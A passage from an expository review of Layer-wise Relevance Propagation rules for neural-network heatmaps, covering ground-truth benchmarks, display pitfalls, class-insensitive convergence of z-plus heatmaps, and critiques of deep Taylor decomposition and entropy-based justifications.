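Researchers don't have a definitive list of the features a network should use in a photograph, so some build data in which they know the answer. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* does this with artificial gene networks. The researchers planted a signal in particular genes, trained a graph neural network to detect it, and checked whether the relevance fell on those genes. A graph neural network combines each node's values with those of its neighbors, so information from the planted signal also reaches the surrounding nodes.

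They planted the signal as a hub with its neighbors, as a pathway of connected genes, or as a cascade in which activity rises from one gene to the next. In all three cases the network classified the test data perfectly. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma always gave the highest relevance to a planted gene, and put about 93 to 98% of the relevance on planted genes. LRP-alpha-beta and z-plus did so in only about 60 to 64% of cases, and put 55 to 67% of the relevance on planted genes. The signed rules were more accurate here, whereas on VGG-16 the rules that favor positive contributions were far more faithful than LRP-0.

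When the signal was in a single gene, all the rules did badly. They ranked the right gene first in at most about a third of cases and gave the planted signal at most 23% of the relevance. The network was only about 80% accurate here, so it may have caused some of the failures.

The exact size of these differences is uncertain. When the same paper compares LRP with other explanation methods, LRP-epsilon puts 72% of the relevance on planted genes for pathways and 77% for cascades, compared with 93% or more in the comparison of rules. The comparison with other methods also reports perfect accuracy for the single-gene task, so something besides the propagation rule must differ between the two sets of results. The advantage of LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma is only slightly larger than this discrepancy.

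*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compares rules on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. A network with three hidden layers takes the values of the three variables and predicts their values a short time later, explaining 99.99% of the variation. The researchers calculated how much each of the three inputs contributed to each of the three outputs at 500 points, which gives 4,500 relevances per method.

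LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma both had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while z-plus had a correlation of 0.68. Squaring the correlations, LRP-epsilon shares about 90% of its variation with gradient times input, and z-plus only 46%. The paper's z-plus heatmaps use z-plus only in the last hidden layer and LRP-epsilon in all the others. Changing the rule in that one layer moves relevance from states with high values of the third variable to states with low values, so a scientist looking for the conditions under which an input matters most could reach a different conclusion.

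The study also derives reference values from the physical equations. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma match them better than z-plus does, but the relevant reference multiplies each variable by a derivative, as gradient times input does. This gives an advantage to rules that behave like gradient times input. The study acknowledges that each reference is a ground truth only for the type of method it was built to match.

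An earlier benchmark avoids this problem by choosing an output that is a sum of separate parts. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. Each grid point has its own function of the local temperature, and the output is the sum of the 458 results. The true contribution of a grid point is then the value of its function. For example, if one point adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 3, the correct relevances are 5 and −3. A z-plus heatmap for a positive output cannot show the −3, and in the benchmark z-plus agreed less well with the true contributions than LRP-0 did.

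Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) present a similar benchmark for convolutional networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They trained a network on 450,000 pictures of circular and square frames to decide which shape covered more area, and it classified slightly more than 99% of the test pictures correctly. In a correct heatmap for "circles", the circles have positive relevance, the squares have negative relevance, and the empty background has none.

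Using z-plus in every layer can't produce this heatmap, because it assigns no negative relevance when the output is positive. A composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers can, because LRP-0 can give negative relevance to neurons that respond to squares, and z-plus then carries that negative relevance down to the pixels. Adding the flat rule in the first layer creates a different error, because it gives background pixels the same share of relevance as the pixels of a frame. With z-plus, background pixels get no relevance because their value is 0.

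Whether this is an error depends on what the heatmap is meant to explain. Mamalakis and colleagues define the correct answer relative to a blank picture, so an empty pixel can't contribute. But they also list ignoring inputs with the value 0 as a weakness of explanation methods. Researchers can measure a rule against a known answer, but that answer still depends on what they choose to count as a contribution.

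### How the display enlarges or hides differences

The method of converting relevances to colors can change how different two rules appear, because it can greatly change one rule's heatmap and leave the other's unchanged. Suppose LRP-0 gives the red, green and blue values of a pixel relevances of 3, −2 and −1. These sum to 0, so the pixel is blank in the heatmap. If the user adds the absolute values instead, the pixel gets 6 and may be among the brightest. If z-plus gives relevances of 3, 2 and 1, the pixel gets 6 either way.

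Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which can make methods look either more or less alike. In the Lorenz-63 study, signed gradients had almost no correlation with the LRP heatmaps and gradient times input, but taking absolute values raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. The correlation between z-plus and gradient times input fell from 0.68 to 0.50 when *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compared only the magnitudes.

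The VGG-16 table combines signed and absolute measures too. LRP-0 puts 73.6% of its absolute relevance on the animal, clearly more than a random heatmap, yet its faithfulness is close to random. This is probably because the dots tend to lie on the animal, but positive and negative dots cancel when the faithfulness test adds them up within a patch. Ranking patches by their total absolute relevance might have given LRP-0 a better score. The correlations between classes also use absolute relevance, so a pixel that changes from strong support for one class to equally strong evidence against the other counts as unchanged.

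Clipping affects how much of a heatmap looks important. With the limit at the 99.5th percentile, as in Gibaru and Nyiri's heatmaps, about 250 pixels in a 224 by 224 image get the strongest color, however much their relevances differ. Suppose the largest relevance is 100 and the 99.5th percentile is 5. A pixel with a relevance of 4 then appears at 80% of full strength, but if the user divides by the maximum instead, it appears at 4% and is practically invisible. Dividing by the maximum makes a heatmap look much sparser if the rule concentrates relevance on a few pixels, but may barely change it if the rule spreads relevance more evenly.

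Scaling each heatmap separately also removes differences in total relevance. Using one scale for all rules keeps those differences, but a rule with very large relevances can make the other heatmaps look empty. It may help to show both versions when comparing rules.

The color scale can mislead if it doesn't have a fixed color for zero. Suppose the lowest relevance is shown as black and the highest as white. A pixel with zero relevance is then medium gray in an LRP-0 heatmap that runs from −10 to 10, but black in a z-plus heatmap that runs from 0 to 10. The background looks brighter under LRP-0, although it has zero relevance in both heatmaps. The usual red and blue scale avoids this by keeping zero white. Huang and colleagues let users of their tool choose other scales, partly for people who are color-blind, and use purple and orange in one of their figures.

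### Which choices matter most

In deep image classifiers, the heatmap changes most between using a signed rule in every layer and switching partway to one that favors positive contributions. Where the switch happens can matter as much as which rules the user picks. For the barn photograph, Huang and colleagues used LRP-gamma in the lower layers of VGG-16 and LRP-0 in the upper ones, and changed only the layer where LRP-0 began. VGG-16 has 38 layers in their software. When LRP-0 began at layer 11, neither the heatmap for "barn" nor the one for "ox" showed a meaningful pattern, but when it began at layer 31, the two heatmaps separated the barn from the horses.

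The choice between z-plus and alpha2-beta1 matters to someone who wants to know what counted against a class. It made no measurable difference to faithfulness on VGG-16, so it matters much less to someone who only wants to find the patches that most influenced the output. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma gave almost the same results on the small Lorenz-63 network and on the artificial gene networks, but they can differ greatly in deeper networks for photographs.

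A very small ε has little effect on the heatmap. Zennit's default of 0.000001 absorbs almost no relevance, so reducing it to 0.00000001 should leave the heatmap looking the same. An ε of 1 matters more because it absorbs half the relevance of a neuron with a total input of 1.

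## Can a clear heatmap ignore the class it is meant to explain?

Gibaru and Nyiri found that on VGG-16, every rule except LRP-0 ranks the pixels in almost the same order for the predicted class and the runner-up. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain this mathematically in *When Explanations Lie*. Rules that pass on only positive shares average the relevance at every layer, and after enough layers the pattern hardly depends on where the relevance started. The choice of class affects only the starting point, so such a rule can produce a clear heatmap that looks the same for every class.

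### How the starting point disappears

Take a layer with two neurons above and two below. Under the z-plus rule, suppose the first upper neuron sends 0.6 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 0.4 to the second, while the second upper neuron sends 0.3 and 0.7. As a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron, this is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column sums to 1, so the layer conserves relevance. Suppose every layer below has the same matrix. Suppose also that explaining class A puts all the relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and explaining class B puts it all on the second, (0, 1). The table shows the first neuron's relevance at each layer.

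| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.3000 |
| 2 | 0.4800 | 0.3900 |
| 3 | 0.4440 | 0.4170 |
| 4 | 0.4332 | 0.4251 |
| 5 | 0.4300 | 0.4275 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because one upper neuron sends 0.6 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and the other sends 0.3. Both columns of the table approach 3/7, or about 0.4286.

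Multiplying the five matrices gives a matrix with nearly equal columns, (0.4300, 0.5700) and (0.4275, 0.5725). If the columns were exact multiples of each other, the matrix would have rank one and would turn every starting point into a multiple of the same pattern. The class could then change only the total relevance, which the usual color scaling removes. With a logit of 12 for class A and 3 for class B, the relevances are about (5.16, 6.84) and (1.28, 1.72). After division by the maximum, both heatmaps show about 0.75 and 1.

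The averaging that smooths z-plus heatmaps therefore removes information about the class along with the noise. It shrinks a difference between two upper neurons by the same factor whether that difference comes from noise or from the class.

Negative shares can prevent the difference between the classes from shrinking. A matrix with the rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also conserves relevance, but it doubles that difference at each layer. After five layers, class A has relevances of 16.5 and −15.5, and class B has −15.5 and 16.5. The two heatmaps have opposite colors, but the relevances are many times larger than the output. If the user displays absolute values, the heatmaps look nearly the same again.

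### What the theorem requires

Real layers have matrices of different sizes and values, and the fractions in them change with the image. Sixt and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size. If the sequence approaches a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal, the product of the matrices approaches rank one.

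LRP can start at any neuron, so every neuron has its own heatmap. Under z-plus, a neuron's heatmap is a weighted average of the heatmaps of the neurons that feed it. These averages differ less from one another than the heatmaps they combine, so heatmaps become more alike toward the top of the network, where the class neurons are.

The condition on orthogonal columns matters for convolutional layers. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the two neurons send relevance to no common input, so there is nothing to average between them. In a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, neurons at different positions never share an input, so heatmaps become alike only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they mix neighboring positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers do. Sixt and colleagues expect considerable mixing at the top of ResNet-50, where the grid has only 7 by 7 positions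 and a few layers of 3 by 3 filters span most of it.

A theorem about infinite products doesn't establish how similar the heatmaps are after 16 layers. A simulation used random matrices with sizes taken from VGG-16 and convolutions reduced to 1 by 1. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the result was a single direction to within the computer's numerical precision, even when half the entries were zero.

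The theorem also applies to the z-B and w-squared rules, because their shares are all non-negative. It doesn't cover alpha2-beta1, which has some negative shares, so whether that rule converges has to be tested by experiment.

### Testing the rules on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network of four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They tested LRP-0, z-plus, alpha2-beta1 and a stronger setting with α = 5 and β = 4. They also tested several methods outside the LRP family, including guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and DeepLift.

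One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 looked identical, and the difference between them was 0.000371 after both were scaled from 0 to 1.

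Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down. This changes the output, so a heatmap that explains the output should change too. For the converging methods, the heatmap stayed almost the same even after randomization reached the convolutional layers. With z-plus, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted heatmap and reported the higher of the two similarities.

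The most direct test leaves the network unchanged, replaces the relevances at an upper layer with random numbers, and passes them down by the rule. It repeats this with a second set of random numbers and measures the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Over 1,000 such runs, every method except LRP-0 and DeepLift reached at least 0.99. The setting with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. On the small network, the similarity for z-plus exceeded 0.999999 after six layers.

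The starting point can still have some influence when the cosine is 0.99. In the worked example, the cosine is already 0.9986 after three layers, when the class still determines where 2.7% of the relevance goes, though a viewer would hardly notice so small a share.

The result for alpha2-beta1 matters most to users who choose the rule to see evidence against a class. If the pattern is nearly the same for every class, a blue patch in the heatmap for "cat" is also blue in the heatmap for "dog", so it can't be read as evidence against "cat" in particular. A larger β helps somewhat, but Sixt and colleagues note that the heatmaps with α = 5 were noisier.

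DeepLift keeps the class visible. It keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance, and a negative weight moves relevance from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange and changed nothing else, DeepLift converged as well. This is good evidence that the exchange preserves the information about the class.

Passing these tests doesn't make a rule good. A method that produced new random dots for every class would pass all of them, and some of the dissimilarity between LRP-0 heatmaps may be noise of this kind. The tests can detect a heatmap that ignores the class, but they don't establish that the differences between heatmaps for different classes are correct.

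Many people had used these rules before anyone identified the cause. Sixt and colleagues suggest that users tend to blame the network for a strange heatmap because nobody knows what the correct one looks like. Popular image collections also label each photograph with a single class, so users seldom had reason to ask for a heatmap for a second class. The problem may do little harm in some applications. Böhle and colleagues used z-plus to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features may be predictive on their own and the scan contains little evidence for a different answer.

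### Whether composites solve the problem

Composites separated the dog from the cat in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' photograph, so they help. Sixt and colleagues tested composites that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and either z-plus or alpha2-beta1 in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper weights changed the heatmaps. Measured by cosine similarity, relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, but it began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional ones.

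As a result, the signed rule determines how much relevance each region of the image gets but has little influence on the details within a region. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe a fixed heatmap that the upper layers can only rescale on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the upper layers can adjust only 64 numbers, however many pixels the image has.

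Suppose one cell of the grid covers a dog's head, and the rule in the convolutional layers always gives 70% of that cell's relevance to the ears and 30% to the fur. If the explanation of "dog" assigns 8 units of relevance to the cell, the ears get 5.6 and the fur gets 2.4. If the explanation of "cat" assigns 1 unit, they get 0.7 and 0.3. Comparing the two heatmaps can still show which animal supports which class. But the ears look more important than the fur in both, so the clearly outlined ears in the "dog" heatmap are no evidence that the network needed ears to recognize a dog.

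This case is idealized, because in practice the cells overlap in the image and convergence within them is incomplete. It still suggests that the higher localization scores of composites could come entirely from the coarse adjustment, so those scores are weak evidence about finer features.

ResNet-50 benefits less from composites. It has only one fully connected layer, so a composite that assigns rules by layer type, such as Zennit's EpsilonPlus, uses a signed rule only there. Below that layer, an averaging layer treats all positions alike, and the last convolutions already mix information across most of their small grid. Sixt and colleagues found that composites did not prevent convergence across the whole image on this network.

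In 2018, Gu and colleagues proposed a different remedy: subtracting a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. In the worked example, subtracting class B from class A after five layers leaves 0.0024 and −0.0024, which rescaling turns into one fully red and one fully blue pixel. This difference does depend on the class, but a reader can't tell from the picture that it makes up only about a quarter of a percent of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction leaves the convergence unchanged.

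### Objections to randomizing from the top

Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers' trained weights and activations unchanged. According to Zheng, Sang and Xu's *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), Binder and colleagues showed in 2022 that this procedure very probably preserves the scale of the activations, so strongly active neurons still contribute strongly.

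Similar heatmaps before and after a network's weights are randomized can come from a real similarity between the trained and the randomized network. If two neurons with activations of 10 and 1 feed the same neuron in the next layer through trained weights of 0.9 and 0.4, they contribute 9 and 0.4, so the first supplies 96% of the input. With random weights of 0.5 and 0.8, they contribute 5 and 0.8, and the first still supplies 86%. A heatmap that highlights the first neuron is therefore correct in both cases.

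Binder and colleagues also pointed out that tests based on randomization and tests that cover parts of the image rank the methods differently. On VGG-16, for example, z-plus is far more faithful than LRP-0 but far less sensitive to the class. Both can be true because a heatmap that marks the only object in a photograph will score well for the predicted class, even if the rule would have marked the same object for any other class. Faithfulness tests that use only heatmaps for the predicted class cannot detect this.

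In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object more broadly that a network with random weights is not the network people use, so testing it doesn't directly measure how well a real prediction is explained. They also argue that an image classifier processes a photograph in much the same way for all classes, detecting every important feature and combining the features into class scores only in the last layer. They therefore don't find it surprising if heatmaps for different classes look alike.

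This second argument is plausible for the lower layers. But if the network separates the classes in its last layer, an explanation of "cat" as opposed to "dog" has to take that layer into account, and a converged heatmap barely does. This is a problem for a user who wants to know why the network output "cat", though not for one who only wants to know which features it detected.

The case against z-plus and alpha2-beta1 would stand without the random-weight tests, so objections to those tests don't defeat it. The comparison between the correct class and a random one and the test with random relevances both use the trained network, and both showed convergence.

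### The same heatmap for "cube" and "sphere"

Arras and colleagues also had results that seemed to contradict the finding. They used a 12-layer network for the question-answering task with cubes, spheres and cylinders. When the question concerned a single object, z-plus heatmaps put most of their relevance on that object, 85% on average, and a different question moved the relevance elsewhere. The share rose to 90% when the network was extremely confident, which they took as a sign that the heatmaps reflect the prediction. They suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers, and they could not confirm that it made the explanations worse in theirs.

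They did not report what happens to the heatmap when the answer changes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type, which reached 93.47% accuracy compared with 93.3% for the original, and computed 1,000 z-plus heatmaps in three versions: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and one for a different question. Changing the question made the heatmaps highlight other regions, but explaining the wrong answer left them visually unchanged.

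The network's design explains the difference. Its convolutional layers reduce the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of positions. The network then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. The question therefore changes the activations in the layers above, and because z-plus divides relevance according to activations, it also changes the heatmap. The answer determines only which output neuron the relevance starts from, and the averaging removes the effect of that choice.

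Both groups can therefore be right about what they measured. The heatmaps highlight the object the question is about, but they hardly depend on the network's answer. Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone retrained only the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" whenever it had answered "cube", the z-plus heatmap would not reveal the change.

The experiment weakens claims about location less. For a question about an object's shape, evidence for "cube" and evidence for "sphere" should both lie on that object, so even perfect heatmaps would highlight the same place for either answer. They would differ in sign or detail, for instance by marking the corners as evidence for a cube and against a sphere. A z-plus heatmap can't show this difference in sign, so it may show quite well where the network got its information without helping to explain why it answered "cube".

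### Why such heatmaps look convincing

Convergence explains why heatmaps for different classes have the same pattern, but not why the pattern looks so much like the object. Zheng and colleagues propose that rules such as z-plus, and methods such as guided backpropagation, partly reconstruct the image. Their main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of very many neurons and random weights that favor no direction. In such a network, the signal these methods send back approximates the image even before it is multiplied by the pixel values.

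Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, which can remove information about the output and make the result look more like the image. An active neuron's weight vector points more toward the image than away from it. Suppose the image is the two-pixel vector (1, 0), and the active neurons have unit weight vectors at angles of 22.5, 67.5, −22.5 and −67.5 degrees from it. If the layer above sends back 1, −1, −1 and 1, the weighted sum is (0, −1.08), which is at a right angle to the image. Discarding the two negative signals leaves (1.31, −0.54), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the image.

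A heatmap that looks like the photograph shows recognizable outlines. The network in the theorem has learned nothing, so a heatmap can show a cat's outline even when the network has not learned to recognize cats. Adebayo and colleagues also noted that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce pictures similar to many heatmaps. Zheng and colleagues still see a use for these methods, and interpret the heatmaps as showing the input information that goes into a decision instead of a score for each pixel. That reading fits the question-answering experiment well, but the theorem covers only random networks with one hidden layer.

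*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* treats the weak response to random weights as a form of robustness. The paper studies averages of heatmaps from many altered copies of an image, such as copies with shifted colors. "Convergence" here means that the average settles as the number of copies grows, not the number of layers. The error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. The constant in front depends on the size of the weights for gradients but not for LRP-alpha-beta, because the LRP fractions depend only on the relative sizes of the contributions. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by 10 does not change those fractions.

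The paper offers this as an explanation of why LRP reacts so little to randomizing the upper layers. It seems at most a partial one, because class sensitivity depends on where the relevances fall, and limits on their size don't determine that. Under z-plus, the bound guarantees that each pixel gets between 0 and 100% of the output whatever the weights are, but a heatmap could move from the cat to the dog without violating it. For alpha2-beta1 and 16 layers, the bound allows a range of 3.2 billion times the output, even looser than Gibaru and Nyiri's bound of 43 million.

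When two composites produce different heatmaps, the cleaner one may come from the rule that averages more. Suppose a user replaces LRP-epsilon with z-plus in the upper layers, and the heatmap changes from scattered dots to a well-defined cat. The old rule may have been too noisy to show what the network used, or the new rule may have averaged away the difference between "cat" and every other class. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, but running the backward pass again for "dog" would help to tell them apart.

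## Does any theory single out the correct rule?

Users who want a better reason for choosing a rule than a clean heatmap usually turn to deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) because they considered the choice among LRP rules mainly heuristic. Their method derives several of the rules from Taylor expansion, a standard technique in calculus, and people have since cited it as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf, who dispute that it is one, quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues that praises LRP's "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

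### Three roots for one neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a straight line through a reference point. If the function is zero at that point, $\tilde{x}$, the point is a root, and the expansion is

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a picture of a building, where the root point is the same picture with the building blurred. The two pictures differ only in the building's pixels, so only those pixels receive relevance.

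For a whole network, such a root is slow to compute and sometimes impossible to find. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore works on one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, picks a root of that function, and takes each input's share of the relevance from the expansion around it. It then repeats the procedure one layer down. An active ReLU neuron is a linear function of its inputs, so its expansion is exact and its roots are easy to find.

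To find one, start at the actual inputs $x$ and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's total input reaches zero. The relevance of input $i$ is then

$$R_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_l w_l v_l}\, R .$$

Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 1), weights (2, −1) and no bias, so its output is 1, and suppose its relevance is also 1. Each of three directions gives a different familiar rule.

| Search direction | Root point | Relevance of the inputs | Rule |
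|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the origin, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | LRP-0 |
| Along the weights, (2, −1) | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | w-squared |
| Along inputs with positive weights, (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | z-plus |

Each pair of relevances sums to 1, yet the second input is evidence against the output in the first row, evidence for it in the second and irrelevant in the third. The rows differ because they compare the inputs with different reference points. In the second row, the second input's reference value is 1.2. Its actual value is only 1, and because its weight is negative, the lower value raises the neuron's total.

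Many other roots exist. Any point $(r, 2r)$ gives a total input of zero, and the relevances are then $2 - 2r$ and $2r - 1$. At $r = 1$, all the relevance goes to the second input, the one with the negative weight. If none of the weights is zero, every split that adds up to $R$ comes from some root, namely $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - R_i/w_i$. For a single neuron, requiring the split to come from a root therefore narrows the choice no further than conservation does.

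### How deep Taylor decomposition picks a root

Montavon and colleagues describe the root point as a free variable, but say it should be an input that could actually occur and should be close to the input being explained. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root gives the w-squared rule. They derive the z-plus rule for inputs that can't be negative and the z-B rule for pixels with a fixed range.

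In the example, however, none of the three roots has a negative coordinate, so all three could occur after a ReLU. The w-squared root is also the nearest, at a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for z-plus and 1.41 for the origin. Montavon and colleagues nevertheless use z-plus for such inputs because the nearest root can lie outside the permitted range, and the nearest root within that range can be hard to find. They therefore search only along a line segment that is certain to contain a root, and z-plus corresponds to the nearest root on that segment.

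They also require that no relevance be negative, which excludes LRP-0. They describe this as assuming that the network contains no contradictory evidence. The assumption is false for the example neuron, whose output would rise from 1 to 2 without the second input.

Even so, a heatmap that assigns the whole output to the first pixel would meet both this requirement and conservation. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so some of them have to come implicitly from the choice of algorithm.

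The w-squared and z-B rules were both tested on a network with one hidden layer, trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Both rules put most of the relevance on the correct digit, and both produced blurred heatmaps. The w-squared heatmaps didn't line up well with the strokes, and the z-B heatmaps lined up better. The theory gives a reason to prefer z-B here, since the w-squared root can contain pixel values that no image has. The better alignment, however, was judged by eye.

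### What happens to the roots in a deep network

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so it is no longer a known function of the activations below. Montavon and colleagues address this with a relevance model. The version that needs no extra training treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant. The constant cancels when calculating each lower neuron's share of the relevance, so the rules for a single neuron can be applied at every layer.

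Sixt and Landgraf object that no such constant can hold for all images. At best it holds within a linear region, a part of the input space where the network's gradient doesn't change. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't relax this condition, because each root must still lie where the rest of the network has the same gradient. These regions can be tiny in a deep network, so the roots in deep Taylor decomposition are limited to the same short range as the gradient, which the method was supposed to avoid.

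The rest of their argument depends on whether a root moves when the input changes slightly. In simplified form, the relevance of a neuron is a slope times a distance from the root, $R_k = g_k (a_k - \tilde{a}_k)$. The next expansion, one layer down, needs the derivative of this relevance. Inside a linear region the slope $g_k$ is constant, so the product rule leaves

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_k} = g_k \left(1 - \frac{\partial \tilde{a}_k}{\partial a_k}\right).$$

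If the root stays where it is, the second term is zero and only the ordinary gradient remains. The chain rule then carries this result down through the layers. With a root $\tilde{x}$ at which the relevance is zero, the relevance of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

With locally constant roots, the method reduces to gradient times input, except that the pixel's distance from the root replaces its value. The roots in the hidden layers no longer affect the result. The method therefore produces the same noisy gradients it was meant to improve on.

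If the root moves with the input, its derivative enters the formula, and the theory sets no limit on that derivative. In a small example network, two inputs with values 4 and 2 each feed their own hidden neuron with weight 1, and the output is $a_1 + a_2 - 2 = 4$. The point (1, 1) is a root, and it gives the hidden neurons relevances of 3 and 1. If the root stays at (1, 1) for nearby inputs, each neuron can pass its relevance to its own input, so the inputs also get 3 and 1.

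The root could instead be $(a_1 - 3a_2 + 3,\ 3a_2 - a_1 - 1)$. For these inputs it is still (1, 1), and because its coordinates always sum to 2, it remains a root when the inputs change. The hidden relevances are still 3 and 1, but the first neuron's relevance is now $a_1 - (a_1 - 3a_2 + 3) = 3a_2 - 3$, which depends only on the second input. The next expansion therefore gives the 3 to the second input, which has no connection to that neuron. The second neuron's relevance is $a_1 - 2a_2 + 1$, which reaches zero if the first input falls from 4 to 3, so its relevance of 1 can go to the first input. The inputs end up with 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, although every step conserves relevance and stays within one linear region.

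Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. Their conclusion applies to the general theory, since nobody uses a root like the one above and assuming a constant factor would exclude it. But that assumption holds at best locally, and even under it, each neuron still has infinitely many roots.

### Do the usual roots meet the theory's condition?

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots behind the usual rules lie in the required region. They used a network with ten inputs, three layers of ten neurons each and random weights, and drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1. For LRP-0, LRP-gamma, w-squared and z-plus, they computed the roots and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region.

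The theory requires every root to have the same gradient as the input, but none of the four rules met this requirement. For one rule, only 38.7% of the roots did. Some roots produced exactly the same output as the input did, so comparing the two could not explain the output.

An untrained network can disprove a general guarantee, but it can't show how often the condition fails in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have far more linear regions.

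Their network had no positive biases, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended so that the origin would be a root. This doesn't help, because the origin can still lie in a different linear region from the input. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 is off when all its inputs are zero, so its output and gradient there are both zero, but its gradient is different at any input that activates it.

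Smooth activation functions would avoid these sharp boundaries, so the root could lie anywhere. But second derivatives would no longer be zero, and each further layer would add higher-order derivatives. Sixt and Landgraf see no clear way to predict how these chains of derivatives behave.

The critique is strong against the claim that theory guarantees LRP's explanations, but weaker against the 2015 paper, which openly treats the root as a choice and derives more than one rule. Montavon and colleagues' 2019 overview, as Sixt and Landgraf quote it, advises users to inspect the layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". LRP's developers therefore seem to use the theory to generate reasonable rules and leave the final choice to the user. If so, a rule whose root lies outside the linear region is an approximation that may still work well, and experiments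 are needed to find out how well.

Deep Taylor decomposition is still useful for interpreting a rule. It shows that z-plus compares the example neuron's inputs with (0.5, 1), so the second input receives no relevance because its value is the same in both.

### Does minimizing entropy settle the choice?

A newer theory treats relevance as a flow along the network's connections. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri require conservation at every hidden neuron. The user also supplies a reference, which assigns a number to every connection, such as its contribution in the forward pass. Among all flows that conserve relevance, the theory selects the one that splits relevance most like the reference at each neuron. The measure of difference is the relative entropy

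$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p$ contains the proportions of the flow and $q$ those of the reference. It is zero if the proportions are equal and positive otherwise.

Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one flow solves this problem, but each choice of reference defines a different problem with its own unique solution. For the neuron with contributions 2 and −1, using only the positive contributions, (2, 0), as the reference gives (1, 0), the z-plus result. Using the signed contributions gives (2, −1), as under LRP-0. Using the squared weights, (4, 1), gives (0.8, 0.2).

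The minimum entropy is always zero, so the solution copies the reference's proportions exactly. Any rule whose fractions add up to 1 and that gives no relevance to connections without a contribution can therefore be the unique solution, if the user takes its fractions as the reference.

Relative entropy compares only absolute sizes here, so the signs need an additional condition. With the reference (2, −1), for example, the split (2/3, 1/3) would also have an entropy of zero. Gibaru and Nyiri exclude it by requiring the signs of the flow at each neuron either to all match the reference or to all be opposite. The reference and this condition therefore determine whether the second input counts for the output, against it or not at all, and minimizing entropy does not affect this.

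The main limitation of their theorem, which they acknowledge, is that it "turns the choice of a rule into the choice of a reference" without identifying a canonical reference or guaranteeing a faithful heatmap.

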